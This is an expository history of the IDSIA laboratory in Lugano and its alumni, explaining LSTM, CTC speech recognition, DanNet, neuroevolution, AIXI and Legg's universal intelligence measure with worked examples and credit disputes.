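# Jürgen Schmidhuber's IDSIA laboratory and its alumni

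## The laboratory in Lugano and the people who worked there

The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, known by its Italian initials as IDSIA, is a public research institute in Lugano, in the Italian-speaking south of Switzerland. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist from Munich, has led a research group there since 1995. Its members developed neural networks that large technology companies later used for speech and text. Researchers at the institute also developed a mathematical theory of intelligence. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on that theory and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

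Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian entrepreneur and philanthropist, founded IDSIA in 1988 through his foundation, which has sister institutes in Martigny and Geneva. According to SUPSI, the canton's university of applied sciences, he wanted research free of university bureaucracy. At IDSIA's 35th anniversary, the former cantonal official Mauro Martinoni recalled visiting in 1993. "The idea was to close it down," he said, as reported by USI (2023), the university in Lugano. A man in shorts and a T-shirt received him, and only a meeting with Luca Maria Gambardella and Carlo Lepori gave him some hope for the institute. Since 2000, IDSIA has been a public institute affiliated with both SUPSI and USI.

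IDSIA was always larger than Schmidhuber's group. Luca Maria Gambardella works there on ant colony optimisation, a method for planning routes and schedules. Simulated ants mark the paths they take, short paths collect marks faster, and later ants favour the paths with stronger marks. USI's *Luca Maria Gambardella* lists him as director of IDSIA from 1995 to 2020, while ALaRI's *Schmidhuber Jürgen* gives Schmidhuber the same title from the same year. KAUST, the Saudi university where Schmidhuber now works, uses the narrower title of scientific director in its profile of him, which fits better with Gambardella's dates. By 2023 the institute had 130 staff under Andrea Emilio Rizzoli, and Schmidhuber was one of three scientific directors.

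Schmidhuber earned his diploma (1987) and doctorate (1991) at the Technical University of Munich and came to Lugano in March 1995. From 2004 to April 2009 he also held a professorship in Munich, which is why some people who did their research in Lugano have Munich degrees. He was a full professor at USI from 2009 to 2021, then moved to KAUST to direct its AI Initiative, keeping his IDSIA post and an adjunct professorship at USI. On 24 September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that he was joining as Chief Scientific Advisor alongside his other positions. He and Sakana AI's chief executive, David Ha, had written *World Models* (2018), a paper on agents that practise inside a simulation they have learned, as Sakana AI (2026) recounted after a symposium in October.

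### A research programme since 1987

Schmidhuber's stated aim, to build a general learning machine that also improves the way it learns, has hardly changed in four decades. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, traces it to his diploma thesis, in which he applied genetic programming (breeding computer programs by variation and selection) to itself, so that the breeding method evolved too. In 1991 he proposed a stack of networks in which each level passed up only what it had failed to predict. A network that predicts its input well needs to store only the surprises, just as a reader learns little from the "u" after a "q". Artificial curiosity uses prediction errors to drive exploration. One network acts, a second predicts what will happen, and the first earns reward when the second is wrong, so it seeks out whatever the two do not yet understand. The Gödel machine,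 from 2003, is a program that searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites any part of that code once it has proved that the change will bring more reward than carrying on as before. It is a mathematical design more than a working system, because such proofs are very hard to find for any program of practical size.

Much of this history comes from Schmidhuber himself. In his 2014 survey of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, he conceded a bias from "special familiarity" with his own group's work. The publication dates are easy to check, but claims about what later inventions owe to those publications are harder to verify. For example, KAUST's profile of him repeats his own view that generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one makes images and the other judges them) are a special case of his 1990 curiosity work.

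### How a network learns, and what LSTM added

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training by gradient descent means measuring the error on an example, calculating how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For example, a simple network might have one weight, w, and output w times its input. If the input is 2, the correct answer is 6, and w starts at 1, then the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step size of 0.1 raises w by 1.6 to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. Another step brings w to 2.92, near the correct value of 3. Real networks do this with many layers and millions of weights or more, and the slope for an early weight is a product of the slopes along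 the path from that weight to the output.

A convolutional network, the usual choice for images in the 2010s, applies the same small filter at every position. For example, sliding the filter (−1, +1) along a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 0, 1, 0, where the 1 marks the edge. The same two weights detect that edge wherever it lies in the row, so the network does not have to learn to detect edges separately at each position in an image.

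Recurrent networks process sequences one item at a time. Their internal state at step t depends on the current input and on the state at step t − 1. For instance, a network that checks brackets could add 1 to its state at every opening bracket, subtract 1 at every closing one, and report an error unless the final state is 0.

In practice, early recurrent networks lost information over long sequences. If each step multiplies the old state by 0.5, a stored value of 1 shrinks to about 0.001 after 10 steps and to less than a millionth after 20. The error signal that training sends back through the steps shrinks in the same way. Suppose a network reads "the keys that the man in the blue coat left on the kitchen table". By the main verb, its state would hold almost no trace of the plural subject, and training would provide almost no gradient for learning to keep that information.

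Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, the vanishing gradient, in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich under Schmidhuber. Their remedy was long short-term memory, or LSTM, which they described in a 1995 technical report and then in the much-cited paper of 1997. An LSTM network keeps its memory in a cell c, which in the now standard version follows the rule

c(t) = f(t)c(t−1) + i(t)g(t)

Here g(t) is the new content. The input gate i(t) sets how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate f(t) sets how much of the old content stays. Both gates take values between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each step from its current input and its own previous output. Suppose the cell holds 1 and the input gate is shut. With f at 0.99, the cell still holds 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100. With f at 1, it holds 1 indefinitely. The error signal is multiplied by the same factors as it travels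 back along the cell, so it survives too. Since the old content enters the sum directly, the network can keep one fact for a hundred steps and drop another at once by setting f near 0.

The 1997 version of LSTM had no forget gate. Its f was in effect fixed at 1, which protects the memory but lets it grow without limit when the input never stops. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the gate in Lugano in 2000. The textbook equation is therefore partly IDSIA's work, although the diagnosis and the first cell date back to Munich.

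### Reward, simplicity and prediction

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and has to find out which actions bring in the most reward over time, without being told the right answer. For example, one slot machine might pay a franc on 20% of pulls and another a franc on 80%. An agent that happens to win on the first machine and stays there earns an average of 0.2 francs a pull. To find the better machine, it must risk some pulls on the other one.

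Rewards often come late and provide no gradient to follow. Faustino Gomez, a senior researcher at IDSIA, used neuroevolution, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Faustino Gomez* describes as artificial evolution applied to control problems such as those in robotics and aerospace. Neuroevolution tests a population of networks on a task, keeps the best scorers, varies their weights and repeats. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) gave the idea a more mathematical basis. Its method keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, draws candidates from it, scores them, and shifts the whole distribution towards a higher expected score. The method needs only the scores, so it works even when nobody can write down how the score depends on the weights.

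The institute's more theoretical work started from simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares a one-line program that prints 1s forever with a program that prints the digits of π, which would be at least ten times as long, so the endless row of 1s is the simpler sequence. Changing the programming language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever x is. No algorithm can compute K in general, because a very short program may run for so long that nobody can tell whether it will ever print x. One can only approach K from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs.

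Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, had used program length for prediction in the 1960s. Legg leads up to the method with a coin. It may be fair, have two heads or have two tails, and each possibility starts with probability 1/3. After four heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives 16/17 to the two-headed coin, 1/17 to the fair one and nothing to the coin with two tails. The prediction for the next toss averages over what remains, which makes the chance of another head 33/34. Solomonoff replaced the three coins with every possible program, and the equal starting weights with

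M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The weight 2^(−length of p) is the chance of producing p by flipping a fair coin for each bit. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit the data so far, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. The probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Solomonoff proved that this predictor converges very quickly to the best possible predictions for any sequence that comes from a computable probability distribution. Like K, it is uncomputable. Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at IDSIA, combined the predictor with reinforcement learning to define an ideal agent, AIXI.

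### The people

Formal supervision is a poor guide to who influenced whom in Lugano. Hutter supervised Legg's thesis, and USI's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Schmidhuber as co-adviser. But Legg thanks Schmidhuber, Gomez and Alex Graves among the colleagues who helped his research, and Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul belonged to the reading group that went through most of his draft. Legg defended in Lugano on 17 June 2008, and two days later the Munich faculty accepted Graves's thesis. Graves did his doctorate at IDSIA with Schmidhuber, according to the Fields Institute's *Frontiers in Recurrent Neural Network Research*.

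The table covers ten people who worked in Lugano. A dash means the information is unknown. NNAISENSE is a company that Schmidhuber co-founded in 2014.

| Person | Role and years at IDSIA | Formal supervisor | Main work there | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Cummins | Postdoc, 1998–1999 | None (postdoc) | Forget gate for LSTM | — |
| Marcus Hutter | Senior researcher and project leader, from 2000 | None (staff) | AIXI | Australian National University |
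| Alex Graves | Doctoral student, degree 2008 | Schmidhuber (Munich) | CTC, a training method for speech and handwriting | Technical University of Munich, then University of Toronto |
| Shane Legg | Doctoral student, 2004–2008 | Hutter | A formal measure of intelligence | USI (finance), then University College London |
| Faustino Gomez | Postdoc, then senior researcher, 2004–2014 | None (staff) | Neuroevolution | NNAISENSE |
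| Daan Wierstra | Researcher, until 2011 at the latest | — | Natural evolution strategies | École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne |
| Tom Schaul | Doctoral student, 2007–2011 | Schmidhuber (Munich) | Natural evolution strategies | New York University |
| Tobias Glasmachers | Postdoc, 2009–2011 | None (postdoc) | Natural evolution strategies | Ruhr University Bochum |
| Dan Cireşan | Postdoc, then senior researcher, from 2011 or earlier | None (staff) | DanNet, fast image networks | Still at IDSIA in November 2014 |
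| Jonathan Masci | Doctoral student, around 2011 | Schmidhuber | DanNet | NNAISENSE (co-founder) |

Some of the dates are uncertain. Those for Cummins and Glasmachers come from Neurotree's *Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ph.D*, an academic family tree that anyone can edit. Gomez's come from The Org's *Faustino Gomez*, though Machine Design's *Faustino Gomez* also places his arrival shortly after his 2003 doctorate in Texas. The Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience's *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Pattern Recognition* (2014) confirms Cireşan's two posts but not when he started them.

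Half of the ten later worked at DeepMind: Legg, Graves, Wierstra, Schaul and Hutter. None of them went there straight from IDSIA, so Lugano was only one of the places where they learned what they brought to the company. Graves first worked in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton and Schaul in New York with Yann LeCun, two of the best-known neural network researchers. Hutter left for Australia long before he joined DeepMind, a move he dates to 2019 in *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*.

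Hochreiter is missing from the table because he studied with Schmidhuber in Munich, before Schmidhuber had a group in Lugano. He is now a professor in Linz, Austria, and founder of the company NXAI. In an August 2026 lecture, he discussed xLSTM, a new version of the 1990s design. According to the abstract published with the video in *Recording available* (Maier, 2026), the computation xLSTM needs grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Hochreiter wants to use it in robots and other machines in the physical world.

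## Graves, Cireşan and Gomez: neural networks taken up outside the laboratory

By 2000, LSTM could retain information for hundreds of steps, but nobody could train it directly on ordinary speech. A speech recogniser splits sound into short overlapping frames, about 200 a second, and training required a correct label for every frame, so someone had to mark where each speech sound began and ended. This was slow and partly arbitrary because neighbouring sounds run into each other. Alex Graves found a way to train the network without these marks.

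### Alex Graves: from speech to the neural Turing machine

Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, kept the LSTM network and changed the meaning of its outputs. In their method, CTC, the network assigns a probability at each frame to every label (a letter or a speech sound) and to an extra symbol, the blank, which means "no label". A path has one symbol per frame. To turn a path into text, CTC merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. With "–" for the blank, the path h h – e l l – l o becomes "hello". Without the second blank, all the l's would merge and the result would be "helo".

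The probability of a text is the sum over all the paths that collapse to it:

p(text) = Σ (product of the path's probabilities, one per frame), summed over all paths that collapse to the text

Suppose a recording has three frames, and in each the network gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to the blank. There are eight paths.

| Paths | Text | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A | A | 0.216 | 0.216 |
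| A A –, – A A | A | 0.144 | 0.288 |
| A – –, – A –, – – A | A | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| A – A | AA | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| – – – | (empty) | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Six paths collapse to "A", and their probabilities add up to 0.792. If "A" is the correct transcript, gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise that total. The transcript doesn't have to mark when the A occurs, because a path counts towards the total wherever in the recording it places the A.

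Adding up the paths for real speech one by one is impossible, because with 61 speech sounds and a blank, one second of speech has 62^200 of them. But all paths that have produced the same part of the transcript by a given frame can share one running total. For "A" there are three totals: paths still before the A, paths on it, and paths past it. After the first frame they are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, after the second 0.16, 0.6 and 0.24, and after the third 0.064, 0.456 and 0.336. The last two of these totals again add up to 0.792. A transcript of n labels needs 2n + 1 totals per frame, which a computer can handle easily.

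Graves and colleagues tested CTC on TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud. They measured the error rate as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each transcript, divided by its length. CTC had an error rate of 30.51%. The best hidden Markov model, the standard statistical method of the time, had 35.21%, and the best hybrid of such a model with the same LSTM network had 31.57%. CTC's lead over the hybrid was only about one percentage point, and it vanished when CTC used its simplest method of reading out the text. The larger gain was in simplicity, because one network with about 115,000 weights did the whole job, while the pure Markov system had more than 900,000 parameters. Gomez and Schmidhuber were co-authors, and the acknowledgements mention helpful mathematical discussions with Marcus Hutter.

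Handwriting presents the same difficulty as speech because joined letters have no clear borders. In 2009, LSTM networks trained with CTC won three handwriting contests at the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition, in French, Arabic and Farsi. They were the first recurrent networks to win such contests.

In September 2015 Google announced that its voice search now used recurrent networks trained with CTC. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, estimates that by 2015–17 networks from his laboratories were on more than 3 billion devices, including all Android phones. This is his own count, and it includes LSTM systems for translation and typing that did not depend on CTC. The laboratory's influence on speech recognition is unusually easy to trace, because Google's engineers used the Lugano method under its own name.

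CTC treats the outputs at different frames as independent, given the network's internal state, so the letter just produced cannot influence the choice of the next. The 2006 paper already noted this weakness. In 2012, while working with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Graves proposed a remedy called the transducer, which adds a second network that takes the text so far as input. Google used a transducer built from LSTM layers in its 2019 recogniser, which runs on the phone itself. Other developers dropped both LSTM and CTC. OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, generates its transcript piece by piece, using the whole recording. CTC is still used with newer kinds of network, including in some versions of Omnilingual ASR, a family of open speech models for more than 1,600 languages that Meta released in November 2025.

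At DeepMind, Graves worked on a different limit of LSTM. Its memory is part of the network, so enlarging it adds weights to train. In 2014 he, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka built the neural Turing machine, a network that can read and write a separate table of numbers. If the network picked a single row, gradient descent would have no slope to follow, so it gives each row a weight and reads the weighted average. For example, with a weight of 0.9 on a row that holds 5 and 0.1 on a row that holds 1, it reads 4.6. A small change in these weights changes the result slightly, so gradient descent can find which direction helps. After training to copy sequences of up to 20 items, the machine could copy much longer ones. Its 2016 successor, the differentiable neural computer, found routes on the London Underground. Graves is now a staff research scientist at InstaDeep, an AI company owned by the drug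 maker BioNTech.

### Dan Cireşan and DanNet

Convolutional networks for image recognition date back to Kunihiko Fukushima's work in 1979, and Yann LeCun's group trained them on handwritten digits in 1989, but large ones took months or years to train on ordinary processors. Many researchers also believed that a deep network had to learn from unlabelled images before it could learn from labelled ones. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano showed that this step was unnecessary by training a plain network without it on a GPU. The network misclassified 0.35% of the digits in the standard MNIST test. The next year they switched to convolutional networks, and Schmidhuber later named theirs DanNet.

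Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber set out the design in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012). Their digit network starts with an image of 29 × 29 pixels. Twenty 4 × 4-pixel filters slide across it, and each produces a map of 26 × 26 numbers showing where its pattern occurs. Max-pooling then divides every map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each, for instance 0.7 out of 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. This shrinks the maps to 13 × 13 and makes the exact position of a stroke matter less. A second round of filtering and pooling reduces them to 3 × 3. Two ordinary layers then turn these maps into ten scores, one for each digit.

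During training, the program repeatedly shifted, scaled and rotated the images, and slightly bent the handwritten characters. The network was therefore rarely trained on the same image twice and could not simply memorise the training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, random shifts of at most 5% cut the error from 28% to 20%, and the other distortions cut it by another 3 points.

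The final step was to average the outputs of several networks. For the digits, Cireşan and colleagues made six extra copies of the data, with the characters squeezed or stretched to different widths, and trained five networks on each of the seven versions. The 35 networks had an average error of 0.44% individually and 0.23% when their outputs were averaged. A single network trained on all seven versions had an error of 0.52%, so the improvement came from the averaging and not from the extra data.

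This work was practical only with GPUs, on which the group's code ran 50 to 100 times faster than serial code on a standard computer. Each of the 35 digit networks took almost 14 hours to train and, at that ratio, would have taken one to two months without GPUs. For Chinese characters, with 3,755 classes and almost 940,000 training images, the group estimated that training each network would have taken more than a year without its GPU code.

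| Task | Error of the averaged networks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.23% | About 0.2% for people |
| Traffic signs | 0.54% | About twice as many errors for people |
| Chinese characters, scanned | 6.5% | 10.01% for the best earlier method |
| Chinese characters, from pen movements | 5.61% | 7.61% for the best earlier method |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11.21% | 18.50% for the best earlier method |

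The traffic-sign result became the best known, because the group had already beaten people at this task in a public contest in August 2011. According to Schmidhuber, his team's DanNet had an error rate of 0.56%, people averaged 1.16%, and the entry from LeCun's group made about three times as many errors as DanNet. He calls this the first superhuman result in a vision contest. The result was narrow, because each picture showed one sign with its outline already marked, and the network only had to choose among 43 kinds. A driver also has to find the sign in the street. And 1.16% is an average, so some people may have done much better.

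The networks' confidence was a fairly good guide to when they were likely to be wrong. In the 2012 tests, Cireşan and colleagues rejected the 1% of images on which the networks were least confident, and the error on the rest fell to 0.24%. They had to reject 6.67% to get down to a single mistake. This matters in a car, where a system can hand over to the driver when its confidence is low.

### DanNet, AlexNet and the question of credit

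Schmidhuber claims that DanNet set off the deep learning revolution in computer vision. His best evidence is that DanNet won four contests in a row before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, where most histories begin. DanNet's wins came between May 2011 and September 2012, in recognizing Chinese handwriting, recognizing traffic signs, segmenting images into regions, and detecting dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. AlexNet was a similar network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton in Toronto.

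Schmidhuber himself cites neural networks that ran on GPUs before DanNet. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung sped up ordinary networks by a factor of 20 in 2004, and Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues sped up shallow convolutional ones by a factor of 4 in 2006. The Lugano code sped up deep convolutional networks by a factor of 60, which made GPU networks, until then a curiosity, fast enough to win contests. Schmidhuber is right to claim priority on this narrower point.

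It is harder to show that AlexNet depended on DanNet. Krizhevsky and his co-authors cite the work from Lugano, so they knew of it, but they might have built their network without it. Schmidhuber says AlexNet differed in using a simpler response function for its artificial neurons and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. He considers neither essential and says that the only really important task at the time was to speed up known techniques with GPUs. If so, the credit should go mainly to whoever made those techniques fast enough, which favours Lugano over Toronto. But by the same argument, DanNet was a feat of engineering that relied on other people's ideas.

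AlexNet also won on a task that the field cared about more. ImageNet had about 1.2 million training images, not many more than the Chinese character set, but they were photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, often in cluttered scenes, whereas the characters were small, tidy and alone in the picture. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer in 15.3% of cases, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Computer vision researchers found this result harder to dismiss as a special case than earlier ones on digits and road signs. DanNet showed first that the approach worked, but AlexNet probably persuaded most of the field to adopt it.

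Andrew Ng, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and led a large deep learning project at Google, said that the Lugano group's work on GPUs and scalability "has substantially influenced my own (and many others') work". The quotation comes from a university news item, USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), where praise is to be expected. Ng's own group had also published on training networks with GPUs in 2009, so he did not get the basic idea from Lugano. Still, he was a competitor with no obvious reason to exaggerate the group's influence, and his statement is better evidence of that influence than the order of the contests.

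A similar dispute surrounds the very deep networks that came next. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber carried the gates of LSTM over to networks that do not process sequences. Each layer of their highway network computes

g(x)x + t(x)h(x)

where x is the input from the layer below, h(x) is the new content, and g and t are gates. Because x can pass through unchanged, the error signal survives a hundred layers or more, as it survives many time steps in LSTM. ResNet, with which Microsoft researchers won the ImageNet contest that December, computes x + h(x). Schmidhuber calls it a highway network whose gates are always open, and the algebra bears him out: set both gates to 1 and the two formulas are the same. The Microsoft researchers described highway networks as concurrent work. Their version is simpler to build and has no gates to train, and it is the one that became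 standard.

### Faustino Gomez and NNAISENSE

Faustino Gomez usually tested his neuroevolution methods on pole balancing. A cart on a short track carries two hinged poles, one ten times as long as the other, and the network must push the cart left or right so neither pole falls. In the hard version, the network receives the positions but not the speeds, so it has to store earlier positions to infer which way the poles are moving.

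In 2008, Gomez published a method called CoSyNE for such tasks with Schmidhuber and Risto Miikkulainen, Gomez's former supervisor. Ordinary neuroevolution breeds whole networks, whereas CoSyNE keeps a separate pool of candidate values for each weight and builds networks by drawing one value from every pool. It scores the networks, breeds new values from the best of them, and shuffles the pools to try each value in new combinations. This keeps a good value from being lost just because it first appeared in a bad network. On the hard version of the task, CoSyNE needed fewer trials than any other method in the comparison. The trials took place in simulation, where a fallen pole does no damage, but a real machine could not withstand many such failures.

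In 2014 Gomez left IDSIA to lead NNAISENSE, which he had founded with Schmidhuber, Jonathan Masci and others. The company grew partly out of the group's earlier industrial work. In 2011 the group had worked with the steel maker ArcelorMittal, and Masci had trained convolutional networks to spot defects in steel. NNAISENSE sold networks for inspecting, modelling and controlling industrial processes, and Startupticker.ch lists customers in steel and glass production, robotics, 3D printing, self-driving vehicles and renewable energy. NNAISENSE also released EvoTorch, a software library for evolutionary search that is close to Gomez's earlier research.

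NNAISENSE's most original research result came from a reunion with Graves. *Bayesian Flow Networks* (Graves, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), whose four authors included Gomez, introduced a new way to generate data such as images and text. Synced's *Alex Graves's Team Latest Work, Bayesian Flow Networks Address Discrete Data Generation* (2023) credits the work to the NNAISENSE research team. Image generators usually start from pure noise and remove it step by step. This works well for pixels, which can change a little at a time, but poorly for letters, since nothing lies halfway between "a" and "b". A Bayesian flow network instead adjusts probabilities, which can move smoothly from equal odds on all letters to near certainty about one.

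Graves (2025), in *Advancing AI with Bayesian Flow Networks*, explains the training with two characters. Alice knows the data and sends Bob noisy messages about it that become more accurate over time. Suppose the true value is 0.5, and Bob starts with a guess of 0 and a confidence of 1. Alice's first message is 0.8, also with confidence 1, so Bob moves to the average, 0.4, and his confidence rises to 2. Her next message is 0.6 with confidence 4. Bob weights each number by its confidence and gets (2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6) / 6 ≈ 0.53, and his confidence rises to 6. He uses Bayes' rule to update each value separately in this way. The neural network takes Bob's beliefs about all the values together as input, because one part of an image or a sentence gives a lot of information about the others. It predicts Alice's next message, and training reduces the gap between the prediction and what she sends.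 When the network generates something new, its own predictions take Alice's place.

Graves writes that the idea goes back to 2010, when it began to bother him that standard text models reveal one symbol completely at every step, in a fixed order. He says the method performs about as well as existing approaches. So far it has been used mainly in biology. *Protein sequence modelling with Bayesian flow networks*, by Atkinson, Barrett and colleagues, describes a 650-million-parameter model trained to generate protein sequences. InstaDeep's *Research Papers* lists the work under the journal Nature Communications. Graves also mentions models for antibodies and three-dimensional molecules.

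InstaDeep developed the method further. Timothy Atkinson, another of the four original authors, led the protein paper, which Graves co-authored. NNAISENSE's current status is less clear. Craft's company directory entry, *NNAISENSE*, lists the company as active and based in Lugano, but such directories are often out of date.

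## Hutter and Legg: a mathematical theory of intelligence and the founding of DeepMind

No computer can run AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, so companies could not copy it and put it to work as they could the laboratory's neural networks. Hutter developed the idea before he joined IDSIA in Lugano. His first paper on it, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, dates from April 2000 and lists a private address in Munich. It already contains the agent, a version with limited computing time, and a way to rank agents by intelligence. Hutter presented the paper at IDSIA on 5 April and at the Technical University of Munich a month later. His technical report *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, dated 16 December 2000, lists an IDSIA address, so he joined the laboratory between April and December.

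At this stage, Schmidhuber mainly funded the work. In the 2001 conference version, Hutter acknowledges a Swiss National Science Foundation grant to Schmidhuber. The foundation later funded a project that Hutter supervised, and it also funded Shane Legg's doctoral research.

Hutter's theory got its name, AIXI, at IDSIA. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted mixture of all environments. Hutter also developed proofs there, and by the time of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) he could show that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. IDSIA gave Hutter a salary, time to develop the mathematics, and a doctoral student who took it further, though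 the original idea did not come from the laboratory.

### One formula for an ideal agent

AIXI lives for a fixed number of cycles, m. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in cycle k as a single line:

a(k) = arg max over a(k) of Σ over o(k), r(k) of … max over a(m) of Σ over o(m), r(m) of (r(k) + … + r(m)) × Σ 2^(−length of q)

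The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a candidate environment that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program that reproduces what the agent has seen so far and yields the future under consideration, with shorter programs weighing more, as in Solomonoff's predictor. The bracket before that sum adds up the rewards in that future. Each Σ over o and r averages over what the environment may send back, and each max selects the agent's best action at that step. The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest value. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that it uses the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

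Suppose only two programs fit the agent's experience so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling them to add up to 1. Under the 3-bit program, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. Under the 5-bit program, left gives 0 and right gives 10. An agent that plans one step ahead calculates an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 for right, so it goes right, although it considers the 3-bit program four times as likely. If it then receives no reward, it discards the 5-bit program, which predicted 10, and goes left from then on.

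Longer plans make the agent explore. If left instead gives a reward of 1 in both environments, while right gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second, then left is better with one step to go, by 1 to 0.6. With ten steps to go, always going left earns 10, but trying right once and then sticking with the better side earns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2 on average. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for when to try something new, at least in theory.

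Pareto optimality is a weaker guarantee than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a self-driving car. Google's system would drive far better than AIXI because it starts with a great deal of knowledge about roads, while AIXI starts with none and could crash many times before it had learned enough.

### Legg's measure of intelligence

If AIXI is the best possible agent, the theory behind it should also be able to score worse ones. Hutter's ranking could already put agents in order. Legg turned it into a number, and in his thesis he describes the specific formulation as his own. The fullest account is Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

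Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program. An agent that earns 0.9 in a 3-bit environment adds 0.9/8, or about 0.11, to its score. A perfect result in a 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because, although it plays chess superbly, chess is complicated and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

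The weights favor agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. The measure averages over environments so that such luck has little effect.

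Legg's thesis also contains a result that counts against simple designs for general AI. For any computable program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence that always does the opposite, so the program gets every bit wrong. This sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because the program plus a short instruction to flip its output can generate it. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. Legg concludes that simple but extremely powerful AI algorithms are impossible. More powerful algorithms exist, but beyond a certain point nobody can prove that a given program is one of them. The argument concerns predictors that must cope with every sequence, though. A short learning algorithm may still do very well on real-world data, which isn't designed to defeat a particular program.

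### From an uncomputable agent to Pacman

The most obvious objection to AIXI is that nobody can run it. Hutter's first answer, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l and gives each one t steps per cycle. Its running time grows as t × 2^l, and 2^l is already about 10^30 when l = 100. Legg admitted in 2008 that attempts to scale the theory down had produced no practical algorithm that the mainstream had adopted.

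Two years later, in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation. Their co-authors included Hutter, by then in Australia, and David Silver of University College London, who later led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. The final version of a longer account, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), appeared in a journal in 2011.

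The approximation makes two replacements. First, it replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. One tree might use only the last bit, another the last two if the last was a 1. The method averages over all trees up to a fixed depth, giving simpler trees more weight. It computes this average with one large tree instead of listing them all. Each node takes the mean of its own estimate and the product of its two branches' estimates, and the result at the root is the weighted average over every smaller tree. Second, the agent plans by sampling some hundreds or thousands of possible futures and averaging the rewards, instead of working through every future.

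The team tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 but identifies the correct side 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the more promising door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two that agree, the chance of being right is about 97%, and the expected reward is about 6.7. The agent had to learn both the odds and the benefit of listening again from its rewards. It came close to the best possible play after 25,000 cycles, with about ten seconds of computing per move.

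It also learned noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a version of Pacman in which it saw only the nearby walls and the food and ghosts in its line of sight. In the team's comparisons, it matched or beat two rival learning programs. Hutter wrote that this success was "finally muting" the complaint that his work was only theory.

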